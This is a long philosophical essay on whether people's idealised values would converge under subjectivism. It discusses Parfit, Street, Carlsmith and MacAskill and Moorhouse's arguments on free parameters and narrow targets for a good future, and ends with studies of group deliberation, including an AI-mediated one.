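Derek Parfit imagined a man with what he called Future Tuesday Indifference. The man cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all about those he will have on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, even though he knows that he will feel the agony and that it will hurt as much as on any other day. Parfit thought this plainly irrational, because pain isn't any less bad on a Tuesday. A subjectivist can't easily agree, since the man has no false beliefs and his preferences are consistent.

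Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) distinguishes two versions of a man who is indifferent to his own pain on future Tuesdays. In the first, his attitude changes at midnight. On Monday he books an operation without anaesthetic for the next day, to spare himself a sore tooth on Wednesday, and hides the telephone so that he can't cancel. When Tuesday begins, he starts to care about the operation and wants to cancel it. He is in conflict with himself, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. We may then be objecting to how the Monday man treats the Tuesday man, and not to a mistake in anyone's reasoning.

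In the second version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is still indifferent to his pain when Tuesday comes. Perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history, he goes through a weekly cycle, and on Tuesdays he notices pain but isn't troubled by it, as a Buddhist monk might be detached from the heat of burning coals. When we imagine Indy in this detail, it seems quite sensible for him to book the operation for a Tuesday.

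Richard Chappell objected in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), that Indy seems sensible only because he hardly suffers on Tuesdays. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding his pain. His preferences may depend on how the pain feels, not on the day itself. To test the attitude Parfit described, we need a man whose psychology is the same all week and who discounts Tuesdays because they are Tuesdays. Chappell has Indy choose what a machine will give him, either intense suffering on Tuesday, after convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems sensible.

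Chappell is right that our sympathy for Indy depends on Indy not suffering much. But Chappell's charge of irrationality rests on intuition, and he doesn't identify a false belief or a contradiction in the man who chooses Tuesday. The man may still seem mad, but he would keep scheduling his operations for Tuesdays even if he knew more facts and reasoned better, so those improvements wouldn't make his values converge with ours.

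### Caligula

The Tuesday man harms mainly himself. Street also discusses Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, who aims to make other people suffer. The real Roman emperor, if the stories are true, also wanted applause, luxury and safety, and a man with such mixed desires might decide on reflection that cruelty interfered too much with his other aims. Gibbard's Caligula has no desires that would count against cruelty.

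He also has no buried sympathy that a vivid description of his victims could awaken. The exercise that would move Denny from the piano to the malaria charity would only make Caligula more eager to hurt them, because he enjoys the details of other people's pain. He knows what made him cruel and doesn't mind. He is patient enough to keep a promise to a victim today if that lets him torture a thousand people next year. It is hard to imagine a human being like this. We tend to picture an ordinary man ignoring his better feelings, which may be why we are so sure he is making a mistake.

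Street accepts that Caligula isn't making a mistake when he tortures people. Realists complain that this leaves him with no reason to stop, since on Street's view he isn't overlooking anything when he gives his victims' agony no weight. According to a comment under exapologist's post, part of Street's reply is to separate moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. We can then say that torture is immoral while admitting that Caligula has no reason, all things considered, to avoid it.

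The commenter thinks this reply has a drawback. It seems true that Caligula is not morally good, whatever anyone's attitudes are. If so, moral truths don't depend on attitudes, and only truths about reasons do. A subjectivist could avoid this by saying that people who call Caligula evil are applying their own standards to him. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith is unimpressed by such moves, which he calls "semantic dances". We can define our words so that a hedonist speaks truly when she says that a robot devoted to paperclips shouldn't make them, but the robot will go on making them, and will still be making no mistake by its own standards.

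Even a realist who is certain that Caligula ought to stop has to explain what would get him to see it. If she can't, she should join Street in expecting him to carry on. Other people can still restrain him, and on Street's view they have excellent reasons to, because they care about his victims.

Caligula is a counterexample to the claim that all possible rational agents would want the same things. He is much weaker evidence about people who now disagree over the future, since hardly any of them resemble him. Carlsmith doubts that many of the selves he might become on reflection would devote themselves to collecting helium or eating bricks, and he thinks none of the plausible ones would torture cats. A subjectivist needs another argument to show that ordinary people's values would not converge.

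### Who chooses the idealising process?

MacAskill and Moorhouse pose a dilemma for subjectivists who hope that reflection will bring people's values together. These subjectivists have to say which idealising process counts. If one process is objectively correct, everyone who followed it might arrive at the same values. But people usually become subjectivists because they doubt that anything in ethics is objectively correct, and a correct way to reflect on values would be much the same kind of fact. A subjectivist could give someone who preferred a different process no reason to follow the supposedly correct one. If each person should instead use the process she prefers, people will use different processes, and there is little reason to think these would all lead to the same values.

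A subjectivist might try to avoid this problem by requiring very little of the correct process, perhaps only that a person learn all the facts. Carlsmith has some sympathy for this idea, because a person who knew everything would have nothing left to learn that could show she had chosen badly. The idea also doesn't seem to require any facts about value.

But even full information isn't obviously neutral. Some people would keep certain comforting illusions forever if they could, and a process that forced the facts on them would override the attitudes that subjectivists want to respect. A being that knew everything would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to build tiny flowing mirrors that compute something he can't understand. It warns him that creating happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. He can't tell whether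 this being has seen something precious that he has missed or has become an alien.

Full information would also be far from enough to settle an agent's values. If, as Hume thought, what we know now can't settle what to want for its own sake, then knowing everything won't either. Idealisers therefore add other conditions, such as empathy, vivid imagination or a calm mood. Carlsmith asks why the mood should be calm rather than passionate. If there were independent truths about value, we could check which mood led to more accurate answers, but subjectivists think there are none.

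The same difficulty arises if we borrow our standards from science. Scientists may do well to prefer simple theories because the truth about nature is often simple. A subjectivist can't give that reason for preferring simple values, since on her view nothing about value is true for an agent until the process of reflection has produced it. So a process rich enough to settle a person's inner conflicts seems to depend on somebody's preferences about how to reflect.

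### Free parameters in values and in reflection

A free parameter is a question in ethics that facts, logic and coherence leave open, so different answers are equally rational. Forethought finds free parameters even among people who agree far more than anyone could expect. Suppose two people reflect for a long time and both become classical utilitarians, who want to maximize total pleasure minus pain. They still have to decide what pleasure is and which experiences contain the most of it. Computers might support a vast range of experiences that nobody has had, including some that a human could not have without becoming someone else.

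Some of their questions are factual. Once they agree on a way to measure pleasure, they can investigate which sizes and types of brain produce it most efficiently. But one may rank long, clear contentment above short, overwhelming ecstasy, while the other ranks them the opposite way. A subjectivist doesn't think anything in the experiences themselves makes either ranking correct.

If the two people aren't both utilitarians, they have still more to settle. They have to choose a theory of welfare, decide whether anything besides welfare is valuable, and weigh different goods against one another. They also need an exact account of how value grows with quantity, which everyday experience does little to help them find. Suppose Ada thinks that the value of a population of equally happy people is simply its size, *n*. Boris holds a bounded view, on which value approaches a ceiling, *K*, of one trillion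 and equals *K*(1 − e^(−*n*/*K*)). For a population of eight billion, Ada's figure is 8 billion and Boris's is about 7.97 billion. For a population of a thousand trillion, Ada's figure is about a thousand times as large as Boris's. Both formulas are consistent, and both fit nearly all the intuitions that Ada and Boris have ever had about real populations.

The process of reflection also leaves some choices open. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how people will resolve conflicts among their preferences, and how much they will care about consistency. People also have to decide how much weight to give their first intuitions relative to simplicity and explanatory power, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far they will let reflection move them from their present views.

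One of Carlsmith's characters, Giovanni, shows how much can depend on these choices. He thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He also thinks that it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He can't consistently keep all three beliefs, but logic alone doesn't determine which to give up. He would give up the third, while a friend who started with the same three might give up the second and stop buying suits.

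Another character, Harriet, has a sadistic desire for her colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Most idealisers would expect her reflective self to lose the sadism. But the wish to be rid of a desire is also a desire, and Carlsmith asks why it should take priority. If reflection favoured whichever desire was stronger, Harriet might keep the sadism. Unlike Caligula, she has a second desire that opposes the first, but reflection will make her kinder only if it gives that second desire enough weight.

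Differences in how people reflect can therefore affect all their other answers. Someone who prizes simplicity may end up with a single good whose value rises in a straight line, like Ada's, while someone who trusts her intuitions may keep a dozen goods and let the value of each level off at a different point.

### Circularity, indeterminacy and passivity

The argument so far assumes that each person's preferences determine a single idealising process and a single result. Carlsmith thinks this may be too optimistic and raises three problems for idealised values.

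The first problem is circularity. If a person's present attitudes determine her process of reflection, she may have no clear process, because people can be as torn about how to reflect as they are about what to value. And if she does clearly prefer one process, she can't be wrong about which to use. She might therefore appeal to the process she would choose if she were already idealised, but this is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting rule to choose one by using the best voting rule. It also isn't enough that a person would endorse the process after going through it. Someone who brainwashed Carlsmith into wanting only paperclips could probably also make him think that he had discovered what really matters.

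One commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests taking many small steps, with people approving each step from the one before, and admits that even simple steps involve value judgements. This would partly protect people from brainwashing, but it would also let each person's starting point influence everything that followed.

The second problem is indeterminacy. The same person might reach different values by different routes, as in Wei Dai's coffee case. Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns altruists into egoists although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it she will think it opened her eyes. Whether she thinks her idealising process should include the novel will therefore depend on whether she has read it.

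*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* raises a related problem for Street. When an agent's own judgements conflict, Street seems committed to saying that the agent has no reason to choose any of the available options. This is hard to believe of a woman torn between two good careers, who seems to have plenty of reasons for each.

Indeterminacy doesn't rule out every kind of agreement. If a woman's reflection could end in many places, and her neighbour's could too, the two ranges might still overlap a great deal, and both might exclude certain conclusions. Carlsmith is willing to tolerate a lot of indeterminacy for this reason. Even if his possible selves disagreed about which future was best, their shared rejection of some futures could still guide him.

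The third problem, passivity, would remain even if reflection always led to a single result. According to one version of the theory, a person should do whatever she would do with full information. If she already has full information, this gives her no guidance, because it amounts to doing whatever she is going to do. Carlsmith concludes that people must at some point create their values by choosing them. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self and its values. If Carlsmith is right, people who ignore their idealised selves need not be making a mistake.

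Lukas Gloor, another critic of moral realism, agrees that people must partly create their values. He thinks morality is under-defined, at least in places. Most people who want to do good impartially can agree that it is better to spend money on reducing poverty than on a luxury watch. But the aim of doing good impartially can be developed into several defensible complete theories, which give different answers in areas such as population ethics. Gloor compares morality to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter are both fit, but they need very different bodies, and thinking more about fitness would not show that either has misunderstood it.

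Gloor also gives a reason why people might reach different views from the same arguments. Some reflect with an open mind for as long as possible, while others form convictions early and protect them. Nobody can stay open-minded forever, because reflection has to end in some view, but Gloor denies that there is one right time to commit. Suppose two friends both find total utilitarianism attractive at thirty. One commits to it, while the other keeps reading and is drawn to something else at forty. If Gloor is right, it may be that neither stopped at the wrong time. His view leaves room for a shared core of morality, so it is less pessimistic than a long list of free parameters might suggest. But the contested areas include how many beings should exist, which is the question Leila and Piet disagreed on.

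### How much does coherence rule out?

Someone who expects convergence could reply that coherence is a much stricter test than subjectivists admit. The free parameters may not be independent, because an answer to one question can limit the answers to others. Suppose there are ten open questions in ethics with three possible answers each, which makes 59,049 combinations. If only one in a thousand is coherent, about 59 remain, and those might have a lot in common.

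But coherence couldn't then choose among those 59. And in its strict sense, coherence rules out much less than this. Theories of rational choice usually define coherent preferences by axioms, such as the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. These axioms exclude Carlsmith's traveller, with her circular preferences about holidays. But under the standard axioms, reversing every preference in a coherent set produces another coherent set. A humanitarian who wants as little suffering as possible is therefore no more coherent than someone who wants as much of it as possible.

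Believers in convergence usually think coherence also requires values to be unified and free of arbitrary exceptions. This requirement would probably exclude the Tuesday man, who can't explain what is special about Tuesdays, but not Caligula, whose values are about as unified as values can be.

Coherence does constrain ordinary people more than it constrains Caligula, because they start with many values that conflict. But it can also break up an agreement, as it might have done for Nora and Tom. In a well-known case from Parfit's work on population ethics, given here with illustrative numbers, world A has a billion people with a welfare of 100 each. Adding a second billion with a welfare of 40, whose lives are well worth living, without affecting the first billion seems to give a result at least as good as A. Then giving all two billion people a welfare of 80 would raise the total from 140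 billion to 160 billion and make everyone equal, which seems better still. If we repeat these steps, we eventually reach an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and we have to conclude that it is better than A.

Many people want to accept each step and reject the conclusion, but they can't consistently do both. Some philosophers accept the conclusion, others reject the first or second step, and a few deny that "better than" has to work in this orderly way. They started with the same intuitions, and trying to make those intuitions consistent led them to disagree.

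People could still agree even if logic doesn't force them to. If nine people in ten gave up the same step, their values would end up close together, even though the tenth person would be just as coherent. The free-parameter argument shows that several answers are available, but not how many people would choose each one. To learn that, we would need evidence about how people reflect.

### Would evidence and logic be up for grabs too?

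The subjectivist's argument may seem to prove too much, because if each person is free to choose how to reflect on her values, perhaps each is also free to choose how to reason about facts. Imagine a man who thinks that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. He applies this rule consistently, so each time it fails he becomes more confident in it, since by the same rule past failures make another failure less likely. If subjectivists can't say that he is mistaken, they can't assume that everyone will at least agree about evidence and logic.

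Street is open to this challenge because she is a constructivist about reasons for belief as well as reasons for action. She has also claimed that constructivism is true from every possible point of view. *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* argues that this claim is inconsistent with her account of reasons for belief. The two may conflict because, if what an agent has reason to believe depends on the agent's standpoint, Street needs to explain why every standpoint, including the strangest, would support her theory.

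Some realists try to make moral facts seem less mysterious by comparing them to facts about which beliefs the evidence justifies. They argue that we must accept facts of this second kind, since otherwise we couldn't justify any belief, including the belief that there are no such facts. Once we accept them, the realists say, moral facts are no longer so odd. A subjectivist could accept the first step without the second. People might be bound by the same standards of evidence but by no common standard for judging whether Leila's plan is better than Piet's.

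A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests that idealising subjectivism might be a temporary theory, to be replaced when someone works out the real nature of morality. Before people understood mathematics and science well, they might reasonably have said that we should believe whatever an idealised version of ourselves would believe. That view seems unattractive now that we have more direct accounts of both subjects. The same could happen in ethics, but that possibility gives us no reason to expect agreement until someone finds an ethical equivalent of proof or experiment.

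Subjectivists can also explain why agents would agree about evidence without supposing that any standard of evidence is correct for everyone. Whatever an agent wants, it will usually do better if its predictions are accurate. The man who bets against experience will keep burning his hand on the stove, and Caligula needs to understand medicine and logistics as well as any aid worker does. Agents with opposite values therefore have the same motive to correct their reasoning about facts, and they can discover many of the same mistakes when they fail to get what they want. Their basic aims aren't tested in this way, because Caligula gets what he wanted when he causes the suffering he planned.

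This explanation works only where mistakes eventually affect what happens. If two theories predict all the same observations, an agent can't find out by trial and error which is true, and her choice between them may depend on how much she values simplicity. Theories about which machines are conscious may be like this. The two classical utilitarians could then agree about which experiences are best, make no mistakes by their own standards of evidence, and still disagree about whether a planet full of computers contained any happiness.

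## How close do values have to be?

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), gives reasons to doubt that a future run by someone whose values are close to a subjectivist's would be nearly as good, by her standards, as one she ran herself. The two classical utilitarians who disagree about a planet full of computers, for example, agree about almost everything else. If such closeness were enough, as a subjectivist might hope, the free parameters that make people's values differ would matter very little to her.

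### A narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the two, and any future better than that is "mostly great". They argue that, on most plausible moral views, very few futures are mostly great.

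MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a free and prosperous world could miss most of the value it might have had. Their essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, and hardly any animal suffers. But its people might own digital minds as we own software, and give them much worse lives than they could have had. They might ban the most valuable experiences, much as most countries ban recreational drugs, or let whoever first reached other stars keep them permanently. They might not notice that anything was wrong. Often no choice is safe. If they gave digital minds the vote, for instance, those minds could soon outnumber everyone else, and someone who thinks human values are especially important might regard the result as a disaster.

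The essay defines a narrow target as one that the future would rarely hit if nobody tried much harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. Two engineers with different tastes will both build something that flies. So a subjectivist can't tell from the narrowness of the target alone how much she would lose if people with nearly her values were in charge. She also needs to know how good the outcome would be, by her own values, if they aimed for something slightly different.

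### When one bad factor spoils the rest

A small disagreement about values could make a future much less valuable if value is a product of several factors. Suppose Maya cares about five features of a future: how many people it contains, and how happy, free, knowledgeable and varied they are. She scores each from 0 to 1. The people in charge care about all of these except variety. They raise the other four scores to 1, and since identical lives take fewer resources to produce, they let variety fall to 0.05. If Maya averages the five scores, this future gets 0.81. If she multiplies them, it gets 0.05. A less ambitious society that scored 0.8 on everything would have almost the same average, 0.8, but its product would be about 0.33, more than six times as high.

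MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy model to show how rare high products are. A future's score is the product of *N* factors, each drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The factors' expected average is 0.5 for any *N*, but their expected product is 1/2^*N*. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03, a future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat 0.48 as the best feasible score here, and only about one future in 65 reaches half of it.

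They think many views have this structure. Under total utilitarianism, value is the number of people multiplied by their average welfare, so a huge population of the wrong kind of being is worth almost nothing. They also compare a future to a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression. She is one problem away from the best life available today, but her welfare may be closer to that of an average person.

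The model's result depends heavily on the factors being independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also be better than most at protecting freedom. If all five factors always had the same value, about 13% of futures would get at least half of the best score, compared with 1.5% when the factors are independent. The result also depends on Maya multiplying the factors to get a future's value. If she thinks that a world of happy, free and nearly identical people would be rather dull but still mostly great, then she doesn't multiply them, and the future could still be mostly great by her values even if the people in charge disagree with her about variety.

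### What strong optimisation does to close views

Even without multiplication, better technology can make a small disagreement cause a large loss of value. The hedonist and the preference satisfactionist would both vote to fund a hospital. Suppose it produces 5 units of pleasure and 5 units of satisfied preference per unit of energy. Later, engineers learn to build one kind of mind that gets 1,000 units of pleasure from the same energy but, because it has so few wants, only 10 units of satisfied preference. They can also build another kind that gets 10 units of pleasure and 1,000 units of satisfied preference.

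If the hedonist fills the universe with minds of the first kind, the preference satisfactionist will rate the result at 1% of what she could have achieved with the second. The hedonist would give a universe full of the second kind the same low rating. Yet each will think the other's minds use energy twice as well as the hospital did. Moorhouse warns in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* against thinking of a future as barren because it achieves a tiny fraction of what is possible. Such a future could still be far better than the present world.

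These numbers are invented, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect large gaps of this kind. Future people could arrange matter in an astronomical number of ways, and the best ways might produce far more value for the resources they use than nearly all the others. They cite a preliminary survey in which more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but this is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built. Their better argument is that anyone unsure whether such gaps exist should give some weight to very large ones, which is enough to make the expected gap large.

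One of the two views may be easier to satisfy than the other in a future that nobody has optimised. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, a Conversations with Tyler interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, MacAskill said that things look much better for a preference satisfactionist. Future beings might not be conscious, but they would probably have preferences and satisfy them.

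Two views in population ethics are even more alike. Totalism ranks populations by adding up everyone's welfare, so *n* people with a welfare of *w* each have a value of *nw*. A critical-level view subtracts a threshold *c* from each person's welfare before adding, so the same population has a value of *n*(*w* − *c*), and a life with welfare below *c* counts as negative. The two views agree exactly about any change that leaves the number of people the same. For example, raising the welfare of eight billion people from 60 to 61 each adds eight billion units of value on both views.

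Suppose the threshold is 50, and a region of space can support either a trillion lives with a welfare of 1 or a hundred million lives with a welfare of 100.

| Who is judging | A trillion lives at 1 | A hundred million lives at 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Totalist | 1 trillion | 10 billion |
| Critical-level theorist | −49 trillion | 5 billion |

The totalist thinks the critical-level theorist's favourite future is 1% as good as her own. The critical-level theorist thinks the totalist's favourite is much worse than leaving the region empty, and that making up for one such region would take 9,800 regions of the kind he likes.

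These figures fit a guess by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. By totalist standards, the ideal critical-level world might have about 1% of the value it could have had, while by critical-level standards the ideal totalist world "might be actively bad". The guess assumes that the most resource-efficient way to produce welfare is to create huge numbers of lives that contain little of it. In the table, a life at 100 takes ten thousand times the resources of a life at 1. If it took only fifty times as much, the region could support twenty billion lives at 100. Their total welfare would be two trillion, so the totalist would also choose them, and the two would agree completely about the best use of the region. They would also agree if the threshold were 0.9 instead of 50, since both would then prefer the trillion lives. How much these two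 lose by disagreeing therefore depends on facts about technology that nobody yet knows.

### Why linear views need such close agreement

On a linear view, a future is mostly great only if people use most of the resources they can reach, and use them almost perfectly. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Each region also counts separately, so the best future repeats the best use of resources everywhere. If people instead repeat a use that is 1% as good, the whole future is 1% as good. More space doesn't help, because the best feasible future would use that space too.

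Someone with a bounded view may need very little agreement from the people in charge. Suppose a common-sense utopia around a single star would take Boris more than halfway to his ceiling. Other people take control of all 10^22 stars within reach and, by his standards, use each one only a millionth as well as he would have. To him, that is still as good as 10^16 well-run stars, so the future is about as close to his ceiling as it could be, as long as they don't also create things he thinks are bad. Someone with a linear view who judged their use of the stars the same way would say they had achieved only a millionth of what was possible.

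MacAskill himself finds the case for a ceiling hard to dismiss. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he imagined a common-sense utopia that lasts five billion years but never leaves the solar system. A linear thinker would have to give it up for a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction, because the gamble has twice the expected value. MacAskill thought this choice was problematic, but he also called the whole subject "a mess" and said that every alternative has serious problems too.

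Anyone who trusts that intuition might accept something like Dichotomy, *Beyond Existential Risk*'s term for the claim that the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or some specific, very high value. Differences between people who build good futures would then hardly matter.

### Which bounded views are relaxed?

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that most bounded views are just as demanding. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, we have to count the alien civilisations that probably exist beyond our reach. There may be so many that humanity can change the total only very slightly, and over a small range any smooth curve is almost a straight line. A person with this view should act as though value were linear.

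The ceiling could instead apply to the difference that our own civilisation makes. The value of the future then depends heavily on how a person combines good and bad things. Suppose that *x* star systems' worth of good things has a value of 1 − e^(−*x*), and that the same amount of bad things has a value of −(1 − e^(−*x*)). People use all 10^22 star systems, and all are wonderful except one, which is terrible. If we count good and bad separately, the good things are worth almost exactly 1 and the terrible star system is worth −0.63, which leaves 0.37. The future isn't mostly great, although only one part in 10^22 of it is bad. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, the value is almost 1.

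A subjectivist who counts good and bad separately therefore needs other people to share her idea of what is bad, and to act on it almost without exception. They can have quite different ideas about which lives are best, since they have so much space that some of what they do will please her. A critical-level theorist of this kind could not accept sharing the future with a totalist, because he thinks the lives the totalist most wants to create make the world worse.

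Only the version that first subtracts the bad from the good is truly relaxed, and MacAskill and Moorhouse find it implausible. If a future's vast quantities of good and bad exactly cancelled out, it would be no better than extinction, yet on this view adding a common-sense utopia around one more star would make the whole future mostly great. They also object to any ceiling on the difference that humanity makes, because it can lead a person to prefer the worse of two gambles, even when the better one is at least as likely to reach every level of total value in the universe and more likely to reach some levels.

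These objections have less force against a subjectivist than against a realist. Strange implications count against a view's truth, which is what the realist is after, but the subjectivist wants to know what she would care about after reflection. If she would care about how things go for her own civilisation, she can answer the objection about gambles by saying that she never wanted to maximise the total value of the universe. The cancelled-out future is harder for her to deal with, since she may find on reflection that she doesn't want one star to make so much difference. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who only needs her own part of the universe to be as she wants it, and the rest to be free of anything she finds repugnant. He thinks such views may be less tenable than they first appear, but "not totally doomed".

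### Being unsure which view to hold

A subjectivist who can't yet complete her idealising process may not know whether it would give her linear or bounded values. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider someone who divides her confidence equally among three utilitarian views. Value has no limits on the first view, a ceiling but no floor on the second, and both on the third. A common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the first view and 0.8 on each of the others. The average is about 0.53, which suggests that even an uncertain person should be fairly content with it.

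That average assumes the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using this method would then have had to cut the unlimited view's influence on familiar choices to less than a billionth of what it had been, simply because there was more space to fill. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is absurd.

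They prefer two other methods. One puts the views on a common scale by making a typical spread of outcomes matter equally on each. The other compares the views in pairs, using whatever the two views seem to have in common. For instance, suffering seems to be equally bad on the first two views, and a positive future seems to be equally good on the last two. Under both methods, reaching the best feasible future matters more on the unlimited view.

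The choice of method for combining the views can reverse a decision. A cautious plan offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with a 5% chance each of a near-best future and extinction. An ambitious plan offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. By the simple average, the cautious plan is much better and the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction, because the second view has no lower limit on value, and on that view dystopia is ten thousand times as bad as the best future is good. When the views' typical spreads are given equal weight, the cautious plan is only slightly better. When the views are compared in pairs, the ambitious plan is far better.

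MacAskill and Moorhouse tentatively conclude that linear views should have the most influence when an uncertain person compares futures that are better than extinction. If they are right, even someone who thinks her values are probably bounded has reason to want very close agreement. They mention one way to resist this conclusion. Before learning anything about our universe, a person with an unbounded view would want most of her influence in worlds where people could create far more value than they can here, perhaps an infinite amount, so she might accept very little influence in this one.

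### Estimates of what the future will achieve

MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that if it does, we should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), he uses exactly 80% and 10% to compare the value of solving two problems. Removing every risk to survival would gain 20% of 10%, or two percentage points of the best feasible value. Making every future in which we survive as good as possible would gain 80% of 90%, or 72 points, which is 36 times as much. Someone who assumes the same chance of survival but has less demanding values, and so thinks surviving futures are typically 80% as good as the best feasible one (as common-sense utopia is on the bounded views above), would get 16 points for each.

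Bentham's Bulldog is more pessimistic, guessing that a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of one optimised for the right view. He also guesses that an unguided world would have less than 10% of the compromise world's value, and so less than 1% of the optimised world's.

The lowest estimate comes from Tyler John, an AI researcher and philanthropic adviser who took part in Tremlett's symposium. He expects a spacefaring civilisation to achieve about 0.0001% of all possible value. He suspects that no more than a handful of other people have exactly his values, and that our descendants will face "razor-thin choices" about what to create. MacAskill asked him how likely people in general were to converge on what is right. John started with one chance in 100 million that they would come to share his exact tastes without being forced to. He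 then added the chance that some form of moral or theistic realism he doesn't understand would bring them together, which he put at one in 10,000. He multiplied this by 0.2 for suitable starting conditions, 0.3 for convergence happening before other values became permanent, and 0.4 for people being strongly motivated by the result:

10^−8 + (10^−4 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 2.4 × 10^−6

Nearly all of the total of about 2.4 in a million comes from realism. The first term is the relevant one for a subjectivist who wants to know whether other people will come to share her values, and it is 240 times smaller than the second.

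John called these figures off the cuff and very sensitive to his assumptions. He then supposed a 1 in 30 chance that well-informed hedonists of his kind have few free parameters left to disagree about, and that 1 in 20 powerful people would become such hedonists after reflection. On those assumptions, people who shared his values would control about 1/600 of all resources in expectation, roughly 700 times his earlier figure. He admitted he had made up these numbers too, but said the exercise made him a bit less pessimistic.

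His position also implies that a person's future values can be too different from her current ones as easily as a stranger's can, which many people would find hard to accept. When MacAskill asked whether John's own values might be slightly different by the following year, John said he did worry about this. An idealising subjectivist who wants to keep learning about her own values can hardly treat every change in them as an almost total loss.

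MacAskill said he always expects subjectivists to hold views like John's, and is confused because they never do. John suggested this could be because people's values are definite only about familiar things on Earth, and people mostly care about the same ones. If so, a subjectivist may have no exact preferences about distant galaxies that other people could fail to satisfy. She would lose much less by letting them decide what to do there, at least until reflection gave her more definite preferences.

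## What the evidence shows about reflection and agreement

Tyler John suspected that people have definite values only about familiar things on Earth. If reflection made their other values definite too, those values might be similar or very different, and the arguments so far leave both possibilities open. Nobody has observed an idealising process from start to finish, but researchers have studied strangers who discuss politics for an hour or a weekend, philosophers who have thought about ethics for decades, computer models of reflection, and the moral codes of whole societies.

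### When people deliberate together

Starting in the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran experiments based on John Rawls's question of what principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Small groups of students discussed several rules for distributing income. Each student's pay depended on the rule the group chose and on an income class she later drew at random. The groups almost always reached unanimous agreement, and most chose to make average income as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Very few chose the rule closest to Rawls's own, which makes the lowest income as high as possible. Frohlich and Oppenheimer got similar results in the United States, Canada and Poland.

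The students didn't need to share any values to agree on this. Any of them might have drawn the lowest income, so a selfish student had much the same reason to want a minimum as one who cared about the poor. A group that wanted a minimum also had to decide how high to set it, which they couldn't work out from facts about incomes.

In 2019, an event called "America in One Room" brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend to discuss five political issues, including immigration and health care. They read briefing papers, talked in small groups and questioned experts. A control group answered the same survey questions but did not attend. The political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most, and came to dislike each other less.

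The control group makes it unlikely that the news that month caused the change. But participants both learned new facts and met new people over the weekend, and we can't tell from the comparison which of these mattered. If two voters came to agree because a briefing paper corrected a mistake about how immigration affects wages, their values may have been the same all along.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, came closer to separating these causes. They recruited 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom and put most of them in groups of about five. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. An AI system then drafted many group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and returned those with the highest predicted group ranking. The members ranked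 these and criticised the winner, which the system then revised. The researchers called the system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree.

Participants rated their own positions before and after the session. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, it rises by 40 points when one person's switch turns a three-to-two split into four to one, so the average effect was about the same as one such switch in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. When asked directly, participants said their view had moved towards the group's in 30% of the rounds and hadn't changed in 60%.

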